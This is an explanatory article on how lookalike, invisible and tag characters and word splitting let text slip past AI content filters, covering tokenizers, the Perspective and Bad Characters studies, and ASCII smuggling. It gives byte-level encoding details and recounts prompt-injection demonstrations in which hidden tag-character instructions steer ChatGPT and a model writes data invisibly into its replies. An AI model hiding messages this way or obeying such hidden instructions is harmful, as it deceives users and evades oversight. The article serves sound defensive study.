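# Lookalike characters, invisible characters and word splitting as ways around AI content filters

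## How a filter and a language model can read the same text differently

Character-level evasion gets text past an AI content filter by changing how the text is encoded or divided, while keeping its meaning readable to the language model behind the filter. A language model is a program that answers or continues text. Companies that offer one to the public usually add filters to catch requests for dangerous material, abuse, and attempts to take control of the model. These filters process text as a computer stores it, which differs slightly from what a person sees. Replacing a letter with a lookalike or inserting an invisible character into a word changes the stored text but not its appearance on screen. The filter may then miss a word that the model still understands.

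Lookalike characters were a security problem long before chatbots, chiefly because they fool people. A web address with one foreign letter in it, for example, can pass for a bank's. The Unicode Consortium maintains the shared numbering of the world's characters, and its technical standard on such spoofing, *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), starts from the observation that a machine can always tell two different character sequences apart, while a person may find it very hard. In a content filter, this exactness is a weakness, because a filter that treats two spellings as unrelated will not apply the rule it has for one to the other.

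### From code points to bytes

Unicode assigns every character in a message a number called a code point, written as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits (base 16, where A to F stand for ten to fifteen). Latin o is U+006F. Cyrillic о, as in Russian or Bulgarian, is U+043E, and most fonts draw the two alike. The separation is deliberate. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, a chapter of the standard, includes the design principle that letters of different scripts are distinct characters even where they share a meaning, sound or appearance. The standard assigns only the numbers, while fonts and the software that draws text determine the characters' shapes on screen, called glyphs. A filter working on the stored message therefore doesn't use the shapes a reader sees.

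Software converts code points into bytes for storage and transmission, nearly always using UTF-8. *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (Yergeau, 2003) defines this encoding. Code points up to U+007F, which cover ASCII (the unaccented English letters, the digits and common punctuation), take one byte. Those up to U+07FF take two, those up to U+FFFF take three, and the rest take four. The leading bits of the first byte give the length of the sequence, every later byte begins with the bits 10, and the remaining bits hold the code point's binary digits.

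In UTF-8, the Latin letter o (U+006F) takes one byte. Hexadecimal 6F is 1101111 in binary, and a leading 0 brings these seven digits to eight, so the byte is also 6F. The Cyrillic letter о (U+043E) takes two bytes because 43E has eleven binary digits, 10000111110. The first byte holds the first five digits and the second holds the other six. With marker bits in front of each group, the bytes are 11010000 10111110, or D0 BE. U+E0041, an invisible copy of the capital letter A, takes four bytes. Its code is written with 21 binary digits and split into groups of three, six, six and six, which gives 011 100000 000001 000001. Adding the marker bits produces F3 A0 81 81.

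Yergeau points out that in UTF-8, a byte in the ASCII range always stands for its ASCII character and is never part of another character's encoding. Older software written for ASCII can therefore handle UTF-8. It also means that a filter searching for the byte 6F, the Latin o, will never match a Cyrillic о, and one searching for 41, the ordinary A, will find nothing in F3 A0 81 81, the invisible tag version of A.

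When the bytes of a message reach a service, several programs process them separately. A simple filter compares them with a list of forbidden words. A guardrail classifier, a separate model that screens text going into or coming out of a language model, splits them into tokens, the numbered units a model processes, and computes a score. The language model also works on tokens, but usually with a different tokenizer, the program that splits the text. A service may also lowercase, shorten or clean the copy that goes to the classifier and send the original to the language model. Any of these steps can lead to different readings of the same message. A person sees only the glyphs on the screen, so their reading can differ from those of the programs.

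### Six families of characters

Homoglyphs are characters that look alike but have different code points. The word "book" spelled with two Cyrillic о's looks right in almost any font, but a search for the ordinary spelling won't find it. Greek ο can also replace Latin o, and the Cherokee letter Ꭺ can replace a capital A. According to paultendo's blog post *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, Unicode's own file of lookalikes contains 6,565 characters.

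Zero-width characters take up no space on screen. One of them, the zero-width space U+200B, marks a possible line break in languages such as Thai and Khmer, which do not put visible spaces between words. If it is inserted after the r of "bread", the reader still sees "bread", but the stored text has six characters instead of five. Two others, the zero-width joiner and non-joiner, control whether neighboring letters connect in scripts such as Arabic. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, programs that analyze text ordinarily ignore such characters, and a spell-checker or a search should filter them out before looking for matches. A content filter that did this would still find "bread". The advice has exceptions because the joiner and non-joiner can affect spelling in some scripts, notably those of India.

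The tag characters occupy the block from U+E0000 to U+E007F, which contains an invisible copy of printable ASCII. Each copy is a fixed distance from its original. In the Unicode Consortium's code chart, for example, the space is U+0020 and its copy is U+E0020. The Consortium introduced the block to label the language of a passage, later deprecated that use, and then gave most of the characters a new use in emoji, where they spell out the region codes behind flags such as Scotland's. The Consortium says they "can express only tag values and never textual content itself", but nothing in a language model enforces that distinction.

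*Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*, a 2024 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, gives a harmless example. It links to a file that seems to contain only a pair of empty square brackets. A small script that prints the name of every character also finds twelve invisible tag characters, which spell "Language Log". What readers saw when they opened the file depended on their software. Some saw empty brackets, one noticed that the brackets were at slightly different heights, and several, mostly on Windows, saw a row of accented letters and boxes because their browsers had picked the wrong encoding and displayed the invisible characters as visible ones.

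Variation selectors are 256 invisible characters meant to choose the appearance of the character before them. For example, the selector U+FE0F after the sign # specifies its emoji version. Putting the same selector after the letter a does not change the letter's appearance, because the Unicode Consortium keeps closed lists of the pairs that have an effect, and ordinary letters with this selector are not on them. The selector still remains in the stored text, and Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) observe in *Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models* that it also survives copying and pasting.

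Text-direction controls exist for documents that mix left-to-right scripts with Arabic or Hebrew. The right-to-left override, U+202E, displays the letters after it in reverse until a closing mark, so the stored word "stressed" appears as "desserts". This usually misleads human readers, because filters and models both process the characters in stored order. Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, put such controls inside the comments and quoted strings of program code. The code appeared to a human reviewer to do one thing, but the compiler, which translates code for the machine, built a program that did something else. A 99-day coordinated disclosure to the affected companies and projects led to patches for dozens of compilers, code editors and code repositories.

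Styled letters are the most noticeable of the families, but readers can still read words written in them without effort. Unicode has separate code points for the bold, italic and script alphabets used in mathematics, so 𝐛𝐫𝐞𝐚𝐝 in mathematical bold shares no character with "bread". Normalization, which replaces different encodings of similar text with one standard form, can turn these letters back into plain ones, but it leaves Cyrillic о unchanged.

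The table gives one character from each family, with its bytes worked out by Yergeau's rule.

| Family | Example | Code point | UTF-8 bytes | Effect on screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyph | Cyrillic о | U+043E | D0 BE | looks like Latin o |
| Zero-width character | zero-width space | U+200B | E2 80 8B | normally none |
| Tag character | tag copy of A | U+E0041 | F3 A0 81 81 | normally none |
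| Variation selector | selector 16 | U+FE0F | EF B8 8F | none after an ordinary letter |
| Text-direction control | right-to-left override | U+202E | E2 80 AE | reverses the letters that follow |
| Styled letter | mathematical bold a | U+1D41A | F0 9D 90 9A | a bold a |

Some evasions use only ordinary characters. "B r e a d" is all ASCII, including the spaces, but it no longer contains the unbroken string "bread".

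### How tokenizers cut text up

A language model processes text as tokens. Its tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary, commonly of between thirty thousand and a few hundred thousand tokens. The tokenizer represents frequent words as single tokens and splits rarer words into pieces. Most models now in use rely on one of three methods for building and applying the vocabulary.

Byte-pair encoding starts from single characters or bytes. It finds the pair of neighboring units that occurs most often in a large body of text, merges that pair into a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the merges in the order it learned them. Most chat models use some version of this method.

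WordPiece, the method behind BERT (a 2018 Google model that many classifiers are built on), also grows its vocabulary by merging, but in the usual description it gives priority to pairs that occur together more often than expected from the frequency of their parts. It also splits new text differently, taking the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of a word, then the longest that matches the start of what is left, and so on. If it can't reach the end of the word this way, it replaces the whole word with a single "unknown" token.

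Unigram tokenizers work in the opposite direction, starting with far more candidate pieces than they will keep. They give each piece a probability and discard those whose removal least worsens the fit to the training text. To split a new word, they score each possible division by multiplying the probabilities of its pieces, then choose the division with the highest score.

Suppose a tokenizer's vocabulary contains "car", "cart", "toon" and all the single letters, and the word to split is "cartoon". WordPiece takes "cart", the longest match from the left, and then splits the rest into o, o, n. A Unigram tokenizer with probabilities of 0.002 for "car", 0.0001 for "toon", 0.0005 for "cart" and 0.01 for each letter chooses "car" + "toon", which scores 2 × 10⁻⁷, over "cart" + o + o + n, which scores 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Byte-pair encoding's split depends on which merges it learned earlier. A small change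 at the front of a word can therefore alter how the whole word is split under one method and have little effect under another, so a classifier and a model with different tokenizers may receive quite different pieces of the same altered word.

A vocabulary of this size is too small to have an entry for each of Unicode's more than 150,000 characters. Many tokenizers therefore use byte fallback, which represents a character without its own token as the bytes of its UTF-8 encoding, one token per byte. A few hundred such tokens are enough to cover any text. *LEGATO 2* (2026), which describes a system for transcribing sheet music, uses 243, which matches Yergeau's specification, under which 13 of the 256 possible byte values never occur in UTF-8. The system's developers chose byte fallback because, when they let byte-pair encoding create vocabulary entries for rare characters in song titles and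 annotations, the model did not learn those entries reliably and performed worse.

Gao and colleagues ran all 256 variation selectors through six tokenizers, and their counts illustrate the fallback to bytes. For Llama-2-Chat-7B, an open model from Meta, 240 selectors (93.75%) became four tokens, 15 (5.86%) became three, and one (0.39%) became a single token. In UTF-8, 240 of the selectors take four bytes and 16 take three, so the counts match one token per byte, except for one selector common enough to have its own token. The tokenizer of the later Llama-3.1-Instruct-8B turned 91.02% of the selectors into three tokens and none into four, presumably because it has a merged token for two of the bytes that these characters share. None of the six tokenizers dropped the selectors, so a character that is invisible on screen can still reach the model as several tokens.

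Whether the model can interpret these bytes depends on what it learned in training. A byte token, like any other token, is a number with a list of learned values attached, and the network learns what a sequence means from the text around it in the training data. A model trained on Russian has seen Cyrillic о constantly. Tag characters are much rarer, but their encoding is very regular. A reader of the Language Log post listed the bytes of the bracketed file as decimal numbers, in which the hidden L is 243, 160, 129, 140. All the letters begin with the same three numbers, and subtracting 64 from the last one gives the ordinary ASCII code, here 76 for L. A network that has learned this shift can apply it to the whole alphabet. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher whom Language Log quotes, inferred from the behavior of chatbots in early 2024 that their training data must have contained such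 characters. This is unconfirmed because the developers have not published the data.

*Between words and characters* (2021), a survey of tokenization, describes byte-level models as dependent on consistent sequences and therefore vulnerable to variation that barely changes how text looks. Unfamiliar byte sequences make any model worse at reading a text, but they affect a small model with little training more than a large one with a lot. A guardrail classifier is normally smaller than the language model it protects, because it has to run on every message and the operator wants it to be fast and cheap.

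### What the filter must lose and the model must keep

An evasion works only if the filter misses the meaning of the text and the model still recovers it. A filter that recognizes the meaning blocks the message. If the model can't recognize it either, the message gets through, but the model replies with a question or nonsense, which is no use to an attacker. Both conditions must hold for the same message, so the chance of success cannot exceed the chance of either one. For example, a disguise that gets past a filter 95% of the time but that the model can decipher only 10% of the time works at most 10% of the time. A report that a trick "bypasses" a filter therefore doesn't establish whether the model can understand the disguised text, which often has to be tested separately.

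The filter can lose the meaning in different ways, depending on what it is.

A keyword filter looks for exact matches to a list of stored strings of code points, so changing, adding or removing one code point is enough to prevent a match every time. The operator can fix this with fixed rules that convert or delete characters before the comparison, provided they know which characters to include.

A guardrail classifier learns from examples, so it can recognize a request in wording that was not among them. But altered characters reach it as unusual tokens, which may lower its score for a harmful message below the blocking threshold. The size of the drop depends on the classifier's tokenizer, its training examples and any earlier text cleaning. BERT's standard tokenizer, for instance, first deletes control and format characters, which repairs words split by zero-width spaces. It also empties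 a message written only in tag characters, so the classifier has nothing to flag, while the language model may still receive every letter.

Developers also train a chat model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it refuses similar requests itself. Getting around this training differs from getting past a separate filter, because the same network has to both understand the disguised text and refuse it. An attacker needs text that the model can still interpret but that differs enough from the training examples that the model doesn't refuse. It is less obvious that this is possible, and a result against a keyword list or a classifier is not evidence that it is.

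Most deployed services combine several of these layers, and some also screen the model's answer. If the answer is in plain letters, an output filter can read it normally, however the request was disguised. An attacker who expects such a filter has to get the model to disguise its answer too, which is a harder task for the model.

### Users who disguise, third parties who hide

One use of these characters is in jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer a request it is meant to refuse. The user is the attacker, knows what the message contains and does not care whether it looks odd. Spaced-out words, styled letters and crude substitutions therefore work as well as invisible characters, as long as they get past the filter and the model can still process the request.

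In prompt injection, a third party places instructions in content that a model will process, such as a web page, an email or a shared document, and the model follows them against the intent of its user or operator. The attacker therefore has to deceive a person as well as a filter. Tag characters and variation selectors suit this purpose because they are invisible, whereas a reader would notice a paragraph of styled letters. Security researchers call hiding readable text in such characters ASCII smuggling. The engineer Riley Goodside drew attention to it with a pasted text that looked innocuous but contained invisible instructions that made ChatGPT produce an image.

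Hidden text can also appear in a chatbot's output, where a filter on incoming text would not detect it. In an Ars Technica passage reproduced on Language Log, Dan Goodin describes how a chatbot's visible answer can end with passwords or financial information written in invisible characters. A user who copies the answer elsewhere, or clicks a link containing the hidden characters, passes on the information without having seen it.

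## Toxic-comment filters and the Bad Characters experiments, 2017 to 2022

Much of the early evidence on character-level evasion comes from filters for abusive comments, which websites were using well before there were chatbots to protect. Perspective, a filter that Google and its unit Jigsaw launched in 2017, appears throughout this research. A website sends Perspective a comment and receives a toxicity score, an estimate of how likely the comment is to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. To train the model, Google and Jigsaw gathered millions of comments and asked panels of ten people to rate them. Jigsaw (2021) announced that the service was processing 500 million requests a day. The New York Times used the scores to choose which comments its moderators should check first and to approve those most likely to pass.

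Perspective only classifies comments, and no program has to answer them, so a disguised insult can be unreadable to every machine on the site as long as people can still read it. A jailbreak must get past the filter and still be readable to the language model, so the results from these years cover only half of what a jailbreaker needs.

### Dots, typos and missing spaces

In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) tested simple edits on Perspective's public demonstration page. On 24 February 2017 they took nine insulting sentences from the page's examples and altered the offensive words by hand, putting a dot between two letters, doubling a letter, swapping two letters, or spacing out the whole word. Applied to "bread", these edits give "br.ead", "breaad", "braed" and "b r e a d". The original sentences scored between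 79% and 91% for toxicity, and the altered ones between 2% and 20%. Adding a single dot caused the largest fall, from 86% to 2%.

The researchers had no access to the model's internals. They submitted text, looked at the score and tried again. Some commenting platforms let every user do the same by showing them Perspective's assessment so that they could reword a comment before posting it.

Nine sentences with edits chosen to demonstrate the attack can't establish its success rate. Hosseini and colleagues also found that Perspective was fairly robust to random changes to offensive words, and that it gave most misspelled or meaningless words a score of 34%. An attacker therefore had to search for an edit that worked. But an edit that worked in one sentence usually worked in others too, so an attacker could build a reusable dictionary of altered spellings. A second experiment suggests why altering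 one word had such a large effect. When the researchers negated the nine sentences with the word "not", the scores stayed between 65% and 84%. The model seems to have relied heavily on the presence of particular words and much less on the sentence's meaning.

Hosseini and colleagues suggested training the model on altered spellings, although they doubted that anyone could cover every variant of every word. They also proposed running a spell-checker first, which could cause more false alarms, and temporarily blocking users whose comments repeatedly failed the filter.

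In *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues tested two of these defences on a larger scale. They rebuilt seven hate-speech classifiers from earlier research, five based on whole words and two on short runs of characters, and attacked each in six ways. A spell-checker helped against typos, bringing one word-based classifier nearly back to its normal performance but leaving another well short.

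Changing word boundaries hurt most of the word-based classifiers more than typos did. One version of the attack split each content word in two at a random point, and the other deleted every space in the comment. The table gives F1 scores for the hateful comments, which combine the share of hateful comments a classifier catches with the share of comments it flags that are hateful. Scores range from 0 for a classifier that catches nothing to 1 for a perfect one. "Retrained" means the researchers had added altered examples to the training data.

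| Classifier | Unaltered text | Spaces added | Spaces added, retrained | Spaces removed | Spaces removed, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, characters | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Neural network, characters | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| CNN+GRU network, words, dataset T1* | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CNN+GRU network, words, dataset T2 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
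| CNN+GRU network, words, dataset T3 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LSTM network, words | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression, words | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The pattern follows from how the classifiers divide text. A word-based classifier of this period had a fixed list of words and replaced everything else with one "unknown" entry. If "bread" becomes "br ead", the classifier receives two unknowns. If a writer deletes all the spaces, the entire comment becomes a single unknown, and the classifier can't distinguish it from any other run-together comment. Retraining can't fix this, since each such comment is a new "word" that will probably never appear again. A character-based classifier still finds the letters of "bread" side by side in "freshbreadtoday" and loses only the character runs that contained a space. A simple defence for this type of classifier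 is to delete all spaces from both the training data and the incoming comments. Neither attack then has any effect, and Gröndahl and colleagues found that F1 fell by at most 0.03.

Gröndahl and colleagues also retested Perspective on the nine sentences from 2017. The same edits now produced scores between 0.38 and 0.94, compared with the 0.02 to 0.20 that Hosseini and colleagues had reported, and Gröndahl and colleagues concluded that Google had updated the model. When they then deleted the spaces and added the word "love", all nine sentences scored 0.37 or below, under the 0.40 threshold below which Perspective labelled a comment "unlikely to be considered toxic". Google's update had countered most of the known edits but not this closely related one. Text without spaces is tiresome to read, but the researchers assumed that a determined abuser would accept that as long as the target understood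 the message.

### Changes that a reader does not notice

A human moderator would easily spot any of these edits. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) looked for edits that people would not see. Spammers had already used such edits. Boucher mentions a 2018 discussion among developers of the spam filter SpamAssassin about zero-width characters in extortion emails. That same year, according to *Fall of Giants* (2021), phishers put these characters inside malicious links to get the links past Microsoft's checks in Office 365. That paper, which appeared two months before *Bad Characters*, identified 24 zero-width characters that could disrupt text-analysis services.

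*Bad Characters* covered a wider range of changes: invisible characters, homoglyphs, reordering by text-direction controls, and deletion. The first three work as described in the previous section. Deletion uses control characters left over from teletypes, such as the backspace (U+0008). If a text contains an X followed by a backspace, software that applies the backspace displays neither, but both remain in the stored text. Deletion is the hardest of the four to use in practice. Copying text from the screen normally omits the deleted characters, so an attacker has to submit the stored text directly, and Boucher found that most web browsers showed visible traces of the trick.

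The researchers treated the attack as an optimization problem. Let f be the system under attack, x the original text and p(x) the altered text. The attacker looks for a p that makes f(p(x)) differ from f(x), or equal some chosen output, using at most b changes. An invisible character, a replaced letter, a deletion pair and a reordering each count as one change, although a reordering takes ten inserted characters.

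The Bad Characters team used differential evolution, a search method that needs only the system's output, to find good positions for the changes. It starts with 32 random candidates, each a list of numbers that encodes where the changes go and which characters they use. For each candidate, the program picks three others, a, b and c, and calculates a + F(b − c), where F is a fixed weight between 0 and 2. It copies some of the resulting numbers into the candidate and keeps the new version if it does at least as well as the old one. After at most ten rounds, the best candidate becomes the attack. The search was often unnecessary, because when the team altered texts by hand at random, the first or second attempt tended to succeed, particularly against classifiers, which have few possible outputs.

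They ran the search against eight systems on five tasks, with budgets from zero to five.

| Task | System | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French translation | Facebook's Fairseq | 500 | quality fell as the number of changes rose |
| Translation | Google Translate and Microsoft Azure | 20 | same pattern, and texts made for one service also worked on the other |
| Toxic comments | IBM's Toxic Content Classifier | 250 | performance fell by up to 75% |
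| Toxic comments | Google's Perspective | 50 | recognition fell as the number of changes rose |
| Textual entailment | a Facebook RoBERTa model | 500, or 100 for a chosen label | attacker's chosen label in up to 80.0% of cases |
| Finding names in text | a BERT model on Hugging Face | 500 | chosen label in up to 90.2% of cases |
| Sentiment analysis | a DistilBERT model on Hugging Face | 500 | chosen label in up to 79.2% of cases |

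Boucher and colleagues report that one change could significantly reduce a vulnerable model's performance, and three made most models useless in practice. In the textual entailment test, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With three possible labels, an attacker who aims for each in turn gets the chosen label about a third of the time without changing anything, so the 80.0% success rate is a rise from about 33%. The name-finding test used a lenient standard, counting an attack as a success if even one token received the chosen label.

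In the entailment test, hiding the model's probabilities and revealing just its final label lowered the attacker's best result only slightly, from 80.0% to 79.6%. With ten changes, the invisible methods harmed the entailment classifier about as much as five older methods that altered the text visibly. An attacker can keep adding invisible changes without making the text look stranger, although a program that counts unusual characters could flag a heavily altered text more easily.

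On IBM's toxicity classifier, homoglyphs, reordering and deletion all worked, but invisible characters had no effect. Boucher thinks the tokenizer probably discarded them. BERT's standard tokenizer also discards such characters, which repairs a word split by a zero-width space but does not undo the other changes. If a tokenizer removes the direction controls from a reordered text, the letters stay in their scrambled stored order, and if it removes a backspace, the stray letter before it remains. In one of Boucher's examples, adding five pairs of a letter and a backspace to a mild insult lowered its toxicity score from 96.8% to 8.2%.

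The translation tests bear more directly on jailbreaks, because a translation system has to recover the meaning of a text. The altered texts often prevented this. Facebook's model turned "The technology is there to do it", with a few invisible characters inside it, into repetitive French nonsense about the environment. Google Translate turned "paypal" with one Cyrillic а into the Russian word for "dad". Such failures help people who post abuse, because they also defeat moderators who depend on translation, but a jailbreak would fail if the chatbot garbled the request in the same way. *Bad Characters* is therefore strong evidence about filters, but not about whether a language model can still understand the altered text. Researchers who later tested guardrails for language models had to check this separately.

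*Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used the same method against systems that check claims by looking up evidence. The attacker altered the evidence, again by differential evolution, to lower a BERT classifier's confidence in the correct verdict. The changes often fell on names and main verbs, the words that tie evidence to a claim, so they also made the evidence harder to retrieve.

### Disclosure and the price of cleaning text

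Boucher writes that the team notified the makers of every product they found vulnerable and gave them time to patch it before publication. The clearest sign of a repair is in Google's search engine. Before the disclosure, a search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, and the same phrase with 250 invisible zero-width joiners returned none. In later experiments, Boucher put altered copies of 100 encyclopedia articles online and searched for them with ordinary spellings. Google now found nearly all the pages that contained zero-width joiners or non-joiners, and Boucher concluded that it had protection against those two characters. It still missed pages altered with zero-width spaces, homoglyphs or direction controls. The results do not show whether the disclosure prompted the protection.

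The team proposed three defences: discarding certain characters before the tokenizer runs, mapping lookalikes to a standard letter, and drawing the text as an image so that optical character recognition can recover what a person would see. Boucher warns that an application's needs or limited computing power can rule out any of them. For example, discarding joiners can change spelling in some scripts, and turning every Cyrillic о into a Latin one would spoil Russian text. Image recognition avoids such rules but runs a second model on every message, which is a serious expense for a service with hundreds of millions of requests a day. Discarding control characters takes little computation, but it isn't enough when they are used to reorder or delete letters. The filter then has to apply the controls, restoring the displayed order and removing the deleted letters, or reject the text.

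### A Perspective model without a vocabulary

Google redesigned Perspective's classifier without relying on a list of suspicious characters. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe a model that processes the UTF-8 bytes of a comment directly. They mainly wanted a single model for many languages, but they also argued that a fixed vocabulary is too rigid for misspellings, emoji and deliberate disguise. If someone changes "bread" to "br3ad", a vocabulary-based tokenizer can no longer use its entry for "bread" and falls back on pieces that may have little to do with food. A byte-based model still receives four of the five original bytes.

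Individual bytes carry little meaning, so the model still has to group them. At each position it considers blocks of one, two, three and four bytes. A small learned function scores each block, and the model converts the four scores into weights that add up to one. It then represents the position as the weighted sum of the blocks and merges neighboring positions to halve the length of the sequence. Training adjusts the scoring function along with the rest of the network, so it can change how the model groups text, which is impossible with a vocabulary fixed in advance.

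To test the design on disguised text, Lees and colleagues took an English set of public comments and altered each letter with a fixed probability. An "a" could become a lookalike such as "4" or "@", and a vowel could disappear. They raised the probability from 0% to 50% in steps of ten points and compared the new byte-based model with the existing Perspective model and two vocabulary-based models. None of the four had received extra training on such text. They did about equally well on unaltered comments. The byte-based model did best at every other level, but all four got worse as the probability rose. This agrees with the survey *Between words and characters*, which points out that byte-level models also depend on consistent sequences.

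Extra training narrowed the gap. Scores here are AUC, the percentage chance that a model ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 50 and a perfect model scores 100. After training on comments with 30% of their letters replaced, the byte-based model reached 86.0, which Lees and colleagues describe as a full recovery. The vocabulary-based mT5-small reached 84.5, which is 2.1 points below its score on clean text. Dropping the vocabulary appears to have helped most with disguises the model had not been trained on.

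The test was also easier than a real attack in one respect, because its substitutions fell at random across the comment, whereas Hosseini and Boucher had each concentrated on changes that lowered the score. Lees and colleagues say they wanted a controlled comparison and did not try to imitate realistic attacks. Their procedure did not include reordered text or characters inserted between letters.

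On 9 December 2021 Jigsaw put the new model into service for ten additional languages, including Arabic and Czech. Languages that Perspective already supported, including English, stayed on their old models, though Jigsaw planned to move them over time. The redesign therefore did not at first affect English comments, which researchers had used to demonstrate the attacks. The version Jigsaw deployed also had 268 million parameters, while the one in the disguise test had 102 million.

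On unaltered English comments from Perspective's own traffic, the new model reached an AUC of 97.7, slightly above the existing Perspective's 97.4. A vocabulary-based BERT model trained on similar comments scored higher in English, at 98.2, but averaged 84.0 over twelve languages, compared with 91.9 for the new model. Processing text as bytes is slow because a word like "bread" becomes five units instead of one. Shortening the sequence and dropping half of the original network made the model fast enough, with a median response time of about 200 milliseconds at launch.

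A year later, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, tested Perspective with a new set of sentences whose toxicity came from their meaning rather than altered spelling. They found serious failures in several categories, so a classifier that is better at detecting disguised words can still miss insults with ordinary spelling.

Perspective's last day of service is 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a separate toxicity tool, and it offers no direct help with moving to another product. Some websites have already replaced Perspective with general language models. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread about the forum software Discourse, one reply recommends a language-model feature that customers can adapt to their own community's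 rules.

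## Tag characters and how well models read them

The research on toxicity filters did not establish whether a language model can still understand disguised text that gets past a classifier. Tag characters allow a clean test because they hide every letter, so a model that acts on a message written in them must have recovered it from the invisible characters.

### From language labels to flags

In the late 1990s the designers of ACAP, a protocol for keeping a user's settings on a server, wanted to mark the language of short texts. One proposal encoded the language in byte sequences that UTF-8 doesn't use. Dürst (2014), in *For v3*, a message to a mailing list on internet standards, recalls that this soon looked like a very bad idea and that the Unicode Consortium proposed tag characters instead. The Consortium deliberately put them in a remote part of the code space, where each takes four bytes.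 A full language label could easily need 20 bytes or more, and Dürst describes this length as a hint that the Consortium did not really recommend tag characters.

*Language Tagging in Unicode Plain Text* (Whistler and Adams, 1999) set out the design of the 97 tag characters. They are copies of the 94 visible ASCII characters and the space, plus one character that announces a language label and one that cancels it. To mark a text as Japanese, a program would write the announcing character and then an invisible "ja", using 12 bytes in total. The characters have no visible form, and software that does not interpret them is supposed to leave them unchanged. The paper reported no known security issues, but both of these properties later helped people hide text.

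Tag characters entered the standard with Unicode 3.1, in March 2001 according to the reference site Compart. Few programs used them, and the Unicode Consortium later deprecated them. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026), a study of whether models follow hidden text, attributes the deprecation to Unicode 5.0, but the Consortium gives version 5.1, whose announcement is dated 4 April 2008 (Cover Pages, *Unicode Version 5.1 Released*, 2008). Deprecation discourages the use of a character in new documents but doesn't remove it from the standard, so the tag characters kept their code points. In November 2010, Whistler, Adams and colleagues retired the original design in *Deprecating Unicode Language Tag Characters* (2010), calling it "an idea whose time never quite came". They expected any effect on internet security to be positive.

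In version 8.0, the Unicode Consortium restored all the tag characters except the announcing and cancelling ones, in anticipation of another use. The Consortium's *Components of The Unicode Standard Version 8.0.0* (2015) dates that version to 17 June 2015. In version 9.0, the Consortium restored the cancelling character too and gave the set its present use in emoji. Only the announcing character, U+E0001, is still deprecated.

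Tag characters found a new use in regional flags. Most flag emoji are built from a two-letter country code, but England, Scotland and Wales share one with the rest of the United Kingdom. According to Emojipedia's *Emoji Flags Approved For England, Scotland, Wales*, the first three approved sequences were "gbeng", "gbsct" and "gbwls". A phone stores the Scottish flag as a plain black flag, the five letters of "gbsct" in tag characters, and the cancelling character, a total of seven code points and 28 bytes. The Unicode Consortium announced the three flags in March 2017 and published *Unicode Emoji 5.0 specification now final* (2017) in May. Individual vendors could decide whether to support flags for other regions, such as California.

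Tag characters have therefore had an ordinary use since 2017, and a message that contains them may simply contain a flag.

### The discovery of January 2024

Riley Goodside posted his demonstration against ChatGPT on 11 January 2024, according to Cisco's *Understanding and mitigating Unicode tag prompt injection*. The security company Protect AI divides his prompt into three parts: an ordinary question about some pasted text, the visible text, which looked like harmless clutter, and a run of tag characters at the end. The hidden part asked for a picture, so a reader could see at once that ChatGPT had obeyed something other than the visible question. Cisco adds that a Twitter user soon found the same weakness in Grok, the site's built-in chatbot.

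Three days later, Johann Rehberger published *ASCII Smuggler Tool* on his security blog, Embrace The Red. The post introduced a web page that converts ordinary text into tag characters and back, so that anyone could check a suspicious passage. Rehberger also showed that the channel worked in the other direction, from model to user. He configured a version of ChatGPT to repeat the user's text in tag characters between the words START and END. Nothing appeared between the two words on screen, but when he copied the answer into his decoder, it recovered the original text.

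Writing hidden text is a different skill from reading it, because the model has to produce the right invisible character for each letter. In a later Embrace The Red post, *ASCII Smuggling and Hidden Prompt Instructions*, Rehberger called the combination of reading and writing hidden text ASCII smuggling. He was particularly worried about systems in which a person approves text before a program acts on it, because that person may approve or forward instructions they can't see. He advised developers to remove tag characters from the model's input and output.

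These were demonstrations, and neither Goodside nor Rehberger reported how often the trick failed. Joseph Thacker, an AI engineer who wrote his own script to produce such text, told Ars Technica, in remarks quoted by Language Log, that both GPT-4 and Claude Opus could understand the tags. Cisco's analysts found little sign at the time that anyone but security researchers was using the technique, although they expected attackers to adopt it.

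### What tokenizers explain

A model can read tag characters only if its tokenizer passes them on and the network has learned which letters they represent. The evidence for the first condition is much better than for the second.

Any tokenizer with byte fallback can pass a tag character to the network, and Gao and colleagues' results for variation selectors suggest that tokenizers do keep such characters. The network then has to learn two shifts to recover the ASCII text, one for hidden letters and another for hidden spaces, digits and common punctuation marks. In the second group, the third byte is 128 instead of the 129 used for letters, and the last byte is the ASCII code plus 128 instead of plus 64. An ordinary space is 32, so the hidden space between "Language" and "Log" ends in 160.

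Cisco offers a simpler explanation, credited to the researcher Rich Harang, in which the tokenizer splits hidden text back into tag characters and the original characters, and the model attends only to the original characters. Taken literally, this is wrong, because a tag character is a single code point with no ordinary letter inside it. A looser version is plausible, in which the tokenizer has merged the first three bytes of each hidden letter into one token, so the model receives a constant prefix followed by one unit that varies. But that unit is not the model's usual token for that letter, so the model must still have learned the connection.

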